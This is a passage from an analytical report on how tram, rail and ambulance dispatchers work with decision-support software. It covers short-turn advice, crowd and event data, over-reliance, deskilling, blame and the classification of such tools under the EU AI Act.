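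Another useful record is how much delay each proposal would avoid. Deutsche Bahn could estimate this afterwards by rerunning the optimiser with the opposite order fixed at the junction. If the total delay rises by only ten seconds, the case was trivial, but if it rises by ten minutes, a rejection deserves a closer look. Dispatchers who often accepted proposals in trivial cases but rarely in important ones would be behaving like the ambulance dispatchers. However, this calculation uses the software's own data, so a proposal that would send passengers onto a packed platform could still appear to save ten minutes.

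To find such cases, the operator needs to know why the dispatcher rejected a proposal. The dispatcher could tap one of a few options, such as a closed track, a crew problem, a crowd or lack of time. ADA-PMB already collects anonymous feedback, which could serve this purpose if the operator can match it to individual proposals. Lack of time should be a separate option because it is not evidence of how good or bad the advice was.

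The reasons dispatchers give for rejecting proposals can't reveal over-reliance, because a dispatcher who misses a relevant fact accepts the proposal. Experienced colleagues could review a random sample of accepted proposals together with the radio recordings, if the operator keeps them, and count how often someone had mentioned a fact that should have changed the decision. Knowing how long each proposal was displayed before the dispatcher accepted it would help them choose cases, but a dispatcher may accept a proposal within two seconds because it is obviously right.

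Hiding advice is harder to justify in ambulance dispatch, where it might delay help. An ambulance service could instead have the system calculate an assignment for every event, including those where the dispatcher chooses by hand, and save it for comparison. If dispatchers and the system mostly pick the same ambulance in complex events, dispatchers lose little by working without it. Where they differ, reviewers could check what the dispatcher had heard before choosing and whether the system's choice could have reached the patient sooner.

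## Ways to combine model predictions with staff knowledge

An operator that knows which facts its software lacks can feed them to the model, let dispatchers enter them, or design the screen so that dispatchers can account for them on their own. Much of the evidence on these designs comes from taxis, power grids and laboratory tasks, so estimating how each would affect a short turn takes some arithmetic.

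### Event calendars, passenger counts and radio calls

The web already lists most planned events, but as text, and a forecasting model requires numerical input. In *Combining time-series and textual data for taxi demand prediction in event areas*, Rodrigues, Markou and Pereira (2018) joined event descriptions from the web to records of 1.1 billion taxi trips in New York. Their neural network converts the words into numbers, gives more weight to the informative parts of the text, and combines the result with past demand. It forecast taxi demand better than other leading methods.

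Average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful event data are to a dispatcher, because the forecast matters most on the few days with an event. Suppose a forecast of a tram's load is wrong by 10 people on ordinary days and by 100 on the 5% of days with an event. The average error is 14.5. If event data halve the error on event days to 50 people, which is still large, the average falls only to 12, an improvement of 17%.

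More recent work uses language models to read the event descriptions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Event-aware analysis of cross-city visitor flows using large language models*, use a language model to extract features of concerts, fireworks and other events from websites and social media. A second model then predicts how many visitors will travel from other cities. This could help an operator plan extra trams days ahead, but it doesn't measure the crowd on a platform at 17:40. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026) tests how well general forecasting models predict pedestrian numbers at special events without first being trained on local data. Such models would suit places that rarely hold events. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) examines whether language models built for mathematical reasoning can predict how events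 affect public transport. To help a dispatcher decide on a short turn, the software would still have to convert any of these forecasts into the number of free places on the next tram.

Live passenger counts help estimate how many free places a tram will have for short-turned passengers. Door sensors count the people on board now, but the tram may fill up before it reaches the stop where those passengers are waiting. A tram with 60 free places four stops away might have 20 when it arrives. The sensors also don't count the people waiting on the platform.

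Transcribed radio calls could supply facts that exist nowhere else. Speech recognition would turn a call into text, and a language model could extract the place, the problem and its expected duration. Small mistakes can matter a great deal, because losing the word "not" from "the junction is not blocked" reverses the message. If a control room received 400 calls a day and the software got 95% of them right, 20 wrong facts would enter the system daily. A dispatcher could confirm each fact before the model uses it, but that takes attention, so the software should request confirmation only for calls that affect a pending decision.

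These sources also differ in how soon a model can learn from them. An operator can look up the concerts of the past three years and add them to its old records, and it can do the same with passenger counts if it kept them. Karlsruhe's operator doesn't record radio calls, so collecting enough examples to train a classifier there would take years, but an optimiser could immediately use a blocked junction reported by radio as a constraint.

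### Facts that dispatchers enter

Dispatchers can also type in a fact and have the software recalculate its advice, as garage clerks in Chicago did with cancelled trips. The invented event-day example shows which fact to ask for. There, the short turn saves 1,500 passenger-minutes and costs the 120 people on board 720, plus ten for each of them who doesn't fit on the next tram. If that tram has k free places, up to 120, the net saving is

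1,500 − 720 − 10 × (120 − k) = 10k − 420

passenger-minutes. It therefore helps only if the next tram has more than 42 free places. A dispatcher doesn't have to estimate the probability of an event or know why the tram is full. One question to the next driver is enough.

A model can use what a dispatcher knows only if its calculation has an input for that information. A classifier trained on delay and position gives the same score whatever the dispatcher types. Its developers could add a rule that blocks a short turn when the next tram is full, but the rule would change the recommendation without changing the classifier's score.

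Manual entries also go out of date. If a dispatcher marks a platform as full at 17:40 and forgets about it, the software will still avoid that platform at 21:00. Entries should expire after perhaps 20 minutes unless somebody renews them. Dispatchers may also count the same delay twice. A crowd has usually slowed the tram already, so the position data may already include the five minutes a dispatcher adds "for the crowd". Asking dispatchers for a quantity, such as the number of free places, avoids this better than asking how busy the tram is.

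### Displaying the missing facts

The screen can at least list the types of information the software never receives, namely crowds, radio calls and crew hours, next to the factors it highlights. A fixed list is easy to produce. But in the house-price experiment, constant reminders of this kind did not clearly improve accuracy, and dispatchers would see the same list dozens of times a day.

It would be better if the software displayed only those facts it lacks that could reverse its current recommendation. With 120 people on board, the number of free places on the next tram could reverse it. With 30 on board, the short turn would save 1,020 passenger-minutes even if nobody fitted on the next tram, so the screen need not mention free places. The software can select facts this way only if it calculates consequences, and only from among the facts its designers thought of.

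AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has proposed two other prompts. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues suggest that a power-grid tool could alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before, and could also ask them whether a recommendation fits what they know. The alert would be little use on a festival evening, when the tool might recommend the line's most common short turn, which would not trigger it. The question covers any missing fact, including those nobody foresaw, but a dispatcher who has to answer it 50 times a day will soon answer without thinking.

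### Several options and the dispatcher's own plan

*Evaluative AI*, an approach that the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, gives people evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to them, instead of giving them a single recommendation to accept or reject. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, already uses a tool of this kind in a control room. The tool, GridOptions, finds ways of relieving overloaded power lines within the next 24 hours. It searches for good plans that differ from one another, so that operators don't receive several versions of the same idea. The paper *GridOptions Tool* reports that these plans are a significant improvement on the strategies operators already knew.

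*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four made no mistakes, two asked a question about the last tasks, and two needed more help. The average success score was 90%. The operators' trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

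Three of the eight then used the tool freely and gave it an excellent score for usability and the lowest possible score for workload. The researchers had picked two of the three because they did well on the earlier tasks. All three used the tool in a calm session, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress might change the results.

They also acknowledge that the test included no case in which the AI's plans were poor. No one used a version with a single recommendation for comparison. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can operate a screen with several options, but not that such a screen reduces over-reliance. The pilots who diverted to Hanover when it was crowded had a ranked list of up to three recommended airports, so more options are not enough if they all come from the same incomplete data.

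Dispatchers also have less time to decide than grid operators planning for tomorrow. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) argues that explanations should suit how experts decide at different levels of risk and time pressure. On that view, a table of five plans may suit a dispatcher planning tomorrow's diversion but be useless when a tram will reach the turning loop in four minutes.

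GridOptions still offers only its own plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose letting operators enter a plan of their own and compare it with the software's. This would let a dispatcher use local knowledge without explaining it. For example, a dispatcher who knows that the platform one stop earlier is wider could enter a short turn there. The software would calculate the effect on waiting times, and the dispatcher could weigh that against the benefit of the wider platform, which the software couldn't calculate.

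The AI4REALNET framework distinguishes three ways of sharing control. In the most cautious, the AI gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person makes and carries out every decision. In joint decision-making, both can observe, decide and act, and each can learn from the other. In the third, the AI runs by itself and people step in when something fails. The framework doesn't recommend one of these for every situation. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include staff of the Swiss and German railways, describes how joint decisions could work when trains need rescheduling. The AI can check the operator's plan, and the operator can check the AI's plans against information that is not in the system. The second check depends on the operator remembering the right fact at the right moment, which most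 of the pilots with recommendations failed to do.

The framework also describes four ways to support a person's own reasoning: making the situation visible, letting people try things out, prompting them to reflect, and showing them patterns in their own decisions. *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) gives examples, such as an operator stating a hypothesis and getting evidence for and against it. A dispatcher might suspect that the next tram will be full. The software could list the tram's unusually long waits at its last two stops as evidence for this, and the 80 free places that door sensors showed ten minutes ago as evidence against it. The evidence then tests an idea the dispatcher has already formed.

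Experienced dispatchers may prefer counterarguments to advice. In *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler report on five two-hour interviews about a dispatching scenario. Novices relied more on formal procedures and experts more on tacit knowledge. The researchers conclude that novices need help finding the right procedure and learning from past cases, while experts gain more from counterarguments than from suggestions. Five interviews can't show that counterarguments would improve decisions, and a dispatcher who is on the radio with a driver may not want to discuss them.

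CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating its tools, including protocols for measuring workload and trust. This progress report contains no results from tests with dispatchers.

### Learning from overrides

When dispatchers log their reasons for rejecting recommendations, the operator can use the log to find data the software lacks. If "track closed" appears 40 times in a month, the operator should connect the software to the list of closures. This needs no machine learning and is probably the most valuable use of the log. The operator can also try to train the model to predict overrides. Hamouche and colleagues suggest that software could draft "if, then, unless" rules from successful past cases. One such rule might be "if a tram is more than ten minutes late and another follows within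 six, then turn it, unless the platform is crowded".

A log that contains reasons only for overrides will distort any rules learned from it. Suppose dispatchers receive 100 short-turn recommendations on crowded evenings. They reject 30, entering "crowd" as the reason, and accept the other 70 without entering anything. Every crowd in the log is then paired with an override, so a model will learn never to short-turn a tram when there is a crowd, even though dispatchers did so 70% of the time. To avoid this, the operator also has to record how crowded it was for a random sample of accepted recommendations.

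Even a complete log records only what dispatchers did and the reasons they gave. Before changing its software to follow dispatchers' decisions, an operator should check whether their judgement adds anything useful that the data lack.

### Testing whether dispatchers add information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that experts can add information even when their predictions are poor, so comparing the dispatchers' accuracy with the model's can wrongly suggest that dispatchers have nothing to add. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, base their method on cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. If experts can distinguish these cases better than chance, they must be using information that is missing from the data.

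In a hypothetical example, 100 late trams have the same delay, position and estimated load. For each one, the dispatcher predicts whether the next tram will be full, and someone later records whether it was.

| | Next tram was full | Next tram had room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher predicted full | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Dispatcher predicted room | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The dispatchers evidently know something about which trams will be full, even though they are wrong 14 times and a model that always predicts "room" is wrong only ten times. An operator who looked only at accuracy would ignore them. The next tram was full in 40% of the cases where they predicted it (eight of the 20) and in 2.5% of the others. If the 20 warnings were assigned at random, about two would fall on full trams, and eight or more would do so only about once in 42,000 attempts.

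The operator can then use their predictions to improve the forecast. The best forecast without them is a 10% chance of being full for every tram in the group. Using them changes the forecast to 40% after a warning and 2.5% otherwise, which reduces the average squared error by a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.0675. Alur and colleagues prove that combining the two sources selectively in this way improves on any feasible algorithm, and they calculate by how much. In their data, algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgement still improved the predictions in certain cases, and the method could identify those cases in advance.

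Whether a warning justifies an override depends on how severe the harm would be. In the event-day example, a dispatcher needs a 78% chance of a full tram to justify an override if the harm is mild, but only 13.5% if it is severe. The chance after a warning is 40%. Overriding on all 20 warnings would lose 7,600 passenger-minutes if the harm is mild and save 30,640 if it is severe.

The test has three practical requirements. Dispatchers must make their predictions before they see the software's, or they may simply repeat them. The outcome must be observable whatever the dispatcher decides, which rules out judging whether a short turn was a good idea. The load of the next tram qualifies, but the operator should count it before passengers from a short-turned tram board, since they could add 120 people. Finally, the random reallocation should move whole evenings rather than single trams, because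 a dispatcher who guesses right about one football match could otherwise get five correct predictions from it.

Real cases rarely match exactly, so an operator will have to group similar ones. If one tram in a group is 11 minutes late and another is 14, a dispatcher who outperforms the model may just be making better use of the difference in delay, which a better model could also do without local knowledge. However, not every operator can build that model. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore examines whether human judgement improves the best algorithm an organisation can realistically deploy, which is also the sensible comparison for a tram operator with few developers.

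*Auditing for Human Expertise* suggests that an organisation might automate a task or restrict overrides if experts add nothing beyond the available data. It would be hasty for a control room to do so after a few months without a festival or a major breakdown, since dispatchers could have added nothing simply because there was nothing unusual to know.

### The stateless operator

Researchers at the University of Konstanz want to store operators' experience in the decision support system. In *Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks*, Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues present a prototype for dispatchers who decide which of two trains goes first, developed with experts from the company that runs Italy's rail network. According to the researchers, most of these dispatchers ignore the existing rule-based advice because it comes without reasons. They rely on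 experience instead, since the same two trains often come into conflict at the same time every day. Newcomers and staff from other regions lack that experience, and the researchers hope to give it to them through what they call the "stateless operator".

The prototype starts with a decision tree, a series of simple questions about things like the section of track, the type of train and the time of day. The tree captures the knowledge of senior operators and selects one of several trained models, which predicts the costs of letting each train go first. The screen shows the path through the tree, the chosen model's three most important features, and the two resulting timetables side by side. It also lists similar past conflicts, with the train the model recommended and the one the operator picked.

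A list of past decisions seems useful for conflicts that recur daily. A stand-in dispatcher could see that colleagues held the freight train on 18 of the last 20 weekdays. But the list doesn't include their reasons. If they held the train because of a temporary speed limit that ended yesterday, a stand-in who followed the list would repeat a decision that no longer makes sense.

In one of the published scenarios, an operator disagrees with the advice, selects a different branch of the tree and gets another model, which favours the other train. The operator may have corrected a real mistake, but if each of three models had an independent 30% chance of wrongly favouring the operator's preferred train, the chance that at least one did so would be 66%. Schlegel and colleagues hope to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing opinion, but a choice of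 models gives operators more chances to find such evidence. Recording the first model's answer before the operator can switch would at least let somebody check later.

A more basic objection is that experienced staff can't put all their knowledge into words, let alone into a tree. The tree also has no question to cover information that has just come in by phone. As with the Karlsruhe assistant, the newcomers the system is meant to help are the least able to notice when its advice doesn't fit. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, that people are poor at checking recommendations from an AI system that processes more data than they can, and that its errors become harder to spot as it improves. They don't discuss the Konstanz prototype. They illustrate their own method with a fictitious example and report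 no trial, while Schlegel and colleagues demonstrate their prototype with two scenarios and likewise report no test with users.

### When the software hands over a case

Instead of giving advice on every tram, software could decide the cases it handles well and leave the rest to dispatchers. In *learning to defer*, developers train a program to make this split. For a case with features x, it hands over if

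model's expected loss given x > person's expected loss given x + cost of interrupting the person

The program estimates both losses from past cases with known outcomes. This can work well when x contains everything that matters. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025), 800 people made 80,000 decisions under time limits, assigning patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital. The researchers used these data in a system they designed to divide each task between an algorithm and a person, with expected results at least as good as those of either alone. Few control rooms could collect so many decisions, and they would have no correct answers to compare short-turn decisions with.

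The more serious difficulty is that both losses depend on x, and x doesn't contain the event. Suppose the model is right on every ordinary day and wrong on the 5% of days with an event. Dispatchers working without it are wrong on 8% of ordinary days and 10% of event days. Overall, the model is wrong 5% of the time and the dispatchers 8.1%, so the program never hands a decision to the dispatchers. If it could hand them only the decisions on event days, the error rate would fall to 0.5%. It can't do this because the two kinds of day look identical in its data.

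Confidence measures have the same limitation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a power-grid assistant by Marot and colleagues that raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that the operator isn't caught unprepared. Such an alarm can warn of unusual data, but not of a festival that is missing from the data.

A crude rule may work better, in which the operator enters the dates and places of events and the software leaves every nearby decision to dispatchers. This doesn't require anyone to know how to calculate an event's effect. Dispatchers should also be able to take over a line at any time, because they may hear of a demonstration before anyone adds it to a calendar. Both methods give dispatchers more decisions on the busiest evenings, so the operator may need an extra person on duty.

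### An illustrative screen for one short turn

The example screen below uses invented figures. It combines live data, facts entered by the dispatcher, and options with their consequences. It leaves out the SHAP bars, because showing feature weights has done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, and it doesn't mark any option as recommended. Each part has some support from the pilots, the house-price experiments or the use of manual entries in Chicago, but nobody has tested the combination.

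At 17:34, a tram with 120 people on board is late and approaching a square with a turning loop. A football match nearby ended four minutes ago, according to the event calendar, which appears at the top of the screen. Below it are three options, always in the same order:

| | Turn at the square | Turn one stop earlier | Run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide by | 17:41 | 17:39 | – |
| People who have to change | 120 | 130 | 0 |
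| Waiting saved in the opposite direction (passenger-minutes) | 1,500 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Free places needed on the next tram to break even | 42 | 68 | – |
| Net saving with 90 free places (average for this time of day) | 480 | 220 | 0 |
| Net saving with 50 free places (driver's report) | 80 | −180 | 0 |

The deadlines follow an idea that Mussi and colleagues describe for power grids. The last time to decide is when an action has to take effect, minus the time it takes to prepare. Here the driver needs two minutes to tell the passengers and set up the turn.

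When the screen opens, the last row is empty. A note marks the 90 free places as an average, not a count. The software prompts the dispatcher for the actual number because it could change the result. At 17:36, the dispatcher calls the driver of the next tram, who reports about 50 free places. The dispatcher enters the number, and the last row fills in. The earlier turn now makes things worse, and turning at the square barely helps.

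At 17:38, a transport warden calls to say that the platform at the square is packed. The dispatcher taps "platform full", and the software removes turning there as an option, without trying to convert the danger into passenger-minutes. The dispatcher lets the tram run to the end of the line, and the log records the choice, both reports, and who made each report and when. Because the software asks for the number of free places whenever it matters, the log will also contain that number for short turns that dispatchers accept. Both entries expire at 18:00.

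The dispatcher has made two radio calls about one tram and may have 130 vehicles to look after, so the screen should open only when a short turn could save a worthwhile amount of time. Even then, the next driver may not answer before 17:41, in which case the dispatcher will have to decide using the average for ordinary evenings and the fact that the calendar lists a football match.

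## Responsibility, skill and fairness in shared decisions

In the invented football example, the dispatcher might turn the tram without an answer from the next driver and leave 100 passengers on a packed platform. The log would then record who made that decision, but not who built a model without crowd data or who gave one person 130 vehicles to look after.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology appears faultless.

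In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

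Operators don't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is publicized immediately and when they could see that something was wrong. A crush on a platform could easily meet both conditions.

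Elish argues from a few accidents and their press coverage, mainly in the United States, and doesn't measure how often operators are blamed unfairly. But even if unfair blame is rare, fear of it could change what dispatchers do. A dispatcher can blame the software after accepting a bad recommendation, but not after overriding a good one.

In the event-day example with a loss of 5,000 passenger-minutes, an override helps passengers on average if the chance of an event is above 13.5%. Suppose a dispatcher expects three times as much blame for each passenger-minute lost through a wrong override as for one lost by following the software. The dispatcher will then override only if

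q × 5,000 > 3 × (1 − q) × 780

which is when q is above 32%. Whenever the chance is between 13.5% and 32%, following the software is safer for the dispatcher but worse for passengers. Blame can also push the other way. If managers treat every accepted mistake as a failure to use the final say, and blame it three times as heavily, the threshold falls to about 5% and dispatchers will override too often. An operator that wants good decisions has to judge both kinds of mistake by what the dispatcher knew at the time.

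### The case for a clear final say

Taking the final say away from dispatchers wouldn't solve the problem. If the software ordered short turns directly, nobody could stop one after hearing that the platform was full. If the dispatcher and the software shared the decision without a rule about which prevails, a driver could have to wait at the points while the dispatcher sorted out the disagreement. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice.

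The stronger complaint is that people are given authority they have no means of using. An inquiry should therefore establish what the dispatcher could have done before judging the choice. If a warden had reported the full platform and the dispatcher had three quiet minutes, the dispatcher should answer for turning the tram there. If the report came in while the dispatcher was listening to an assault in another vehicle, the manager who set the staffing level has more to answer for. A supplier should answer for a screen that presents an average load as a live count.

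*KARL GF5 Leitfaden* (Alpers, Krings and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the research project behind the Karlsruhe assistant, distinguishes assistance technology, which leaves decisions to people, from delegation technology, which decides for them. The Karlsruhe assistant belongs to the first group and Britain's Automatic Route Setting to the second. But the same software can move from one group to the other depending on how it is used. A dispatcher who accepts every suggestion unread for lack of time has in effect delegated the decision.

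The guide also sets out who might have to pay for damage. In 2023, Germany had no law specifically on liability for AI, so claims relied on contracts, product liability and the general duty of care. The outcome could depend on how much control each party had over the system. Companies are largely free to divide the risk between themselves by contract, and Alpers and colleagues advise them to specify what the software should achieve and who is liable if it fails. A tram operator should also insist on a list of the facts the software never receives. Otherwise, a supplier could exclude liability for missing data in general terms, and the operator might discover only after an accident that the exclusion covered missing data about crowds.

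### Practice and the shortage of experienced staff

Giving dispatchers the final say is of little use if they lose the skill to exercise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice on which an operator's judgement depends. Designers automate the ordinary cases and leave people the ones the machine can't handle. But people learn to handle difficult cases by dealing with ordinary ones and seeing the results, so someone who mostly watches will be out of practice when they have to step in. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have this experience.

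Short turns are rare enough to make this a concern. Briem's Karlsruhe counts come to about 2,700 shortened trips a year, or 77 for each of the 35 dispatchers if each handles an equal share. If software suggested nine in ten of these before the dispatcher thought of them, each dispatcher would find only about eight a year unaided.

Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases and that unused skills deteriorate. In 2009, an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Two of its three pilots had little experience of aircraft other than highly automated Airbuses, and one account treats the pilots' loss of manual skill as a main reason they failed to recover from a stall. But Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so some loss of skill can be acceptable.

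*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of patients examined without AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. No similar measurement for dispatchers appears to exist.

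The best reply to Bainbridge is that many control rooms are losing this skill anyway. In Karlsruhe, many dispatchers are about to retire, and their replacements don't yet have the skill. The realistic choice is whether newcomers learn with or without the software. A newcomer working without it may never notice a tram that should have turned, while a suggestion from the software at least draws attention to it. But accepting a suggestion teaches little unless the newcomer first forms an opinion and later learns what happened to passengers.

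Dispatchers already have to spend some hours driving each year, and the operator could add simulated incidents to those hours for them to handle without the AI's recommendations. Hiding a random tenth of the AI's proposals in real work would also give them some practice. If their decisions in those cases steadily worsened over several years, that would be evidence that they were losing skill.

### Who gains from recorded knowledge

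Software that supports new dispatchers needs the knowledge of the experienced dispatchers they replace. An experienced dispatcher who spends days explaining when not to turn a tram gives the operator knowledge it can keep after the dispatcher leaves. Whether the dispatcher benefits is less certain, since being the only one with that knowledge offers some protection against being replaced. Alpers and colleagues suggest that projects of this kind should ask who benefits, who decides, and whether staff take part in the changes. They also ask whether an agreement between the employer and staff representatives could prevent job losses.

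Dispatchers learned much of their local knowledge on paid shifts, and passengers suffer if it disappears when they retire, so dispatchers don't have a right to keep all of it to themselves. A fair arrangement would give them working time for interviews that record this knowledge, a say in how the operator uses the results, and a guarantee that nobody loses a job because of the interviews. Dispatchers close to retirement might agree readily, but those with 20 years still to work have more to lose.

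Recording radio calls raises harder problems. A driver can't report a jammed door without using the radio, so asking each driver for consent offers no real choice. The assault signal also opens a microphone in the vehicle, which can pick up passengers who haven't agreed to be recorded. Limits on what the operator may do with the recordings protect people better than asking for consent. The software could extract "junction blocked, reported by a driver at 17:36", discard the driver's name and delete the audio soon afterwards. Staff representatives could also negotiate a ban on using the recordings for discipline, except perhaps after a serious accident.

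Under these limits, colleagues can't use the audio to check whether a dispatcher missed an important fact, and the operator can't learn which drivers' reports are reliable because names aren't kept. The operator could keep a small random sample of calls for review, with names removed, but it should probably give up on reliability scores for drivers. Scores would be useful on a few difficult evenings, but drivers who fear being scored might report less every day.

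### Drivers who explain decisions they did not make

Data on drivers can also mislead because they omit the reason for an action. A Chicago driver who cut a hold short to catch a green light could count as non-compliant. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem at Hyundai's Shucle service in South Korea, where software assigns several passengers to one vehicle and keeps changing its route.

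Researchers interviewed 16 drivers, aged 58 on average, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The software chooses the route, the order of stops and the arrival estimates, and is meant to be efficient across all passengers. A detour can therefore be efficient overall and still annoy everyone already on board. Passengers ask the drivers to explain these choices, but the drivers have little training in how the software makes them.

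One driver described watching passengers in the mirror as soon as a detour appeared on the screen. Another apologised for late arrivals as if they were the driver's own fault. Drivers also made up explanations, saying another passenger had joined or the route was the most efficient overall. Some took shortcuts or let people out near the designated stop, and one admitted to speeding to make up time. The system may log a changed route but not the reason for it, and passengers' ratings count towards the driver's evaluation.

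The study relies on drivers' own accounts, and the researchers found some of the drivers through managers, so it can't show how common these practices are or what passengers think. But a tram driver who has to tell 120 people to get out is in a similar position, and faces them all at once. Those passengers want to know when the next tram comes and whether they will fit on it. The dispatcher's SHAP display wouldn't help, because it shows things like the delay contributing 0.45 to a score. The dispatcher could add one sentence with both facts to the instruction sent to the driver.

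Sohn and colleagues warn against turning this hidden work into another set of performance measures. An operator could still use drivers' accounts to improve the service. If drivers keep apologising for short turns at the same stop, for example, the operator should review its rule for that stop, and it doesn't need to know which driver apologised most.

### Passengers on board and passengers further on

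Good explanations don't settle whether the 120 passengers should have had to get out. In the invented example, they lose six minutes each, or 720 passenger-minutes, while people waiting in the opposite direction save 1,500, or five minutes each if there are 300 of them. Adding up the minutes favours the short turn, but it treats a minute on a platform after being sent off a tram as equal to any other minute.

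The operator could give the extra wait of people who have to get out a higher weight, w. The net saving is then

1,500 − 720w

The short turn is worthwhile only while w is below about 2.1. If the operator thinks a forced change is slightly more than twice as bad as an ordinary wait, the tram should carry on, even though the facts of the evening are the same. The right weight may be far higher for some passengers, such as someone in a wheelchair or someone who will miss the last train home, but a door sensor counts each of them as one person.

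Repeated short turns also concentrate the losses. If the last stops on a line lose their tram on 40 evenings a year, a regular passenger there who waits six extra minutes each time loses four hours. Each short turn may save time overall, so an operator that checks them one by one won't notice the pattern. The operator could limit how often the same stops lose service, and accept a smaller total time saving in return.

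A dispatcher with four minutes to decide is poorly placed to make these choices. A supplier is no better placed, but its default settings will apply if nobody else chooses. Alpers and colleagues observe that, strictly speaking, the people who write the rules of a rule-based system make its decisions. The public body that commissions the service should therefore consult passengers and dispatchers, then set the priorities and publish them.

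Public priorities have drawbacks. Well-organised districts may lobby for better treatment, and no committee can foresee every situation, so dispatchers should still be able to depart from the priorities when they know something the rules don't cover. But an unpublished weight also favours some passengers over others, and the passengers it disadvantages can't object.

### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

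The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including a duty to design them for human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this list. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

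A dispatcher's final say doesn't keep a tool off the list. The draft states that only the intended purpose matters, and that a supplier can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a person to confirm each output. Applied to the tools in this field, the draft suggests the following:

| Tool | Plausible status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on short turns or bus holding | Not high-risk | It improves the service but doesn't directly protect road infrastructure |
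| Live translation between control room and drivers | High-risk if a critical road traffic body uses it | The draft gives this as an example |
| Choosing a spare driver by location and remaining hours | Not high-risk | The criteria are objective and external |
| Ranking drivers by how often they follow instructions | High-risk | It evaluates workers' behaviour |
| Scoring emergency calls or choosing an ambulance | High-risk | Annex III lists emergency dispatch |
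| Transcribing emergency calls | Not high-risk | It doesn't evaluate or classify the call |

For road traffic, a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component and its user is a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems that the state has identified as critical. Software that analyses traffic to improve its flow, without directly changing anything that affects safety, is not high-risk. Software that advises on short turns is similar, and a tram company is often neither a road authority nor such an operator. The translation example doesn't fit this reading well, because control rooms and drivers usually belong to transport companies. A supplier of software that interprets radio calls therefore can't safely assume that the software is exempt.

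A feature that blocks short turns onto crowded platforms is also hard to classify. It is meant to prevent injuries, but under the draft's definition, a safety component must do this by directly protecting the infrastructure. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive.

Whether the rules on worker management apply depends on what the operator does with the data. They probably don't cover a tool that warns only the dispatcher about a possible mistake, provided it isn't designed to press for more output. An AI system that used the override log to rate dispatchers for their managers would be high-risk. If people read the log without AI, these rules don't apply, but data protection law still does.

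The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply more clearly to ambulance services. If the Welsh ambulance desk were in the EU, a score next to each emergency call would count as high-risk, even though a clinician decides which calls to open.

Railways and aviation are not in the list of critical infrastructure in Annex III. Their AI systems can still be high-risk if they are regulated products or safety components of such products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover this condition. A dispatch assistant such as Deutsche Bahn's is unlikely to meet it as long as signallers and separate safety systems prevent dangerous movements.

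None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For AI in regulated products, they will now apply from 2 August 2028.

### Whether the Act makes explainability mandatory

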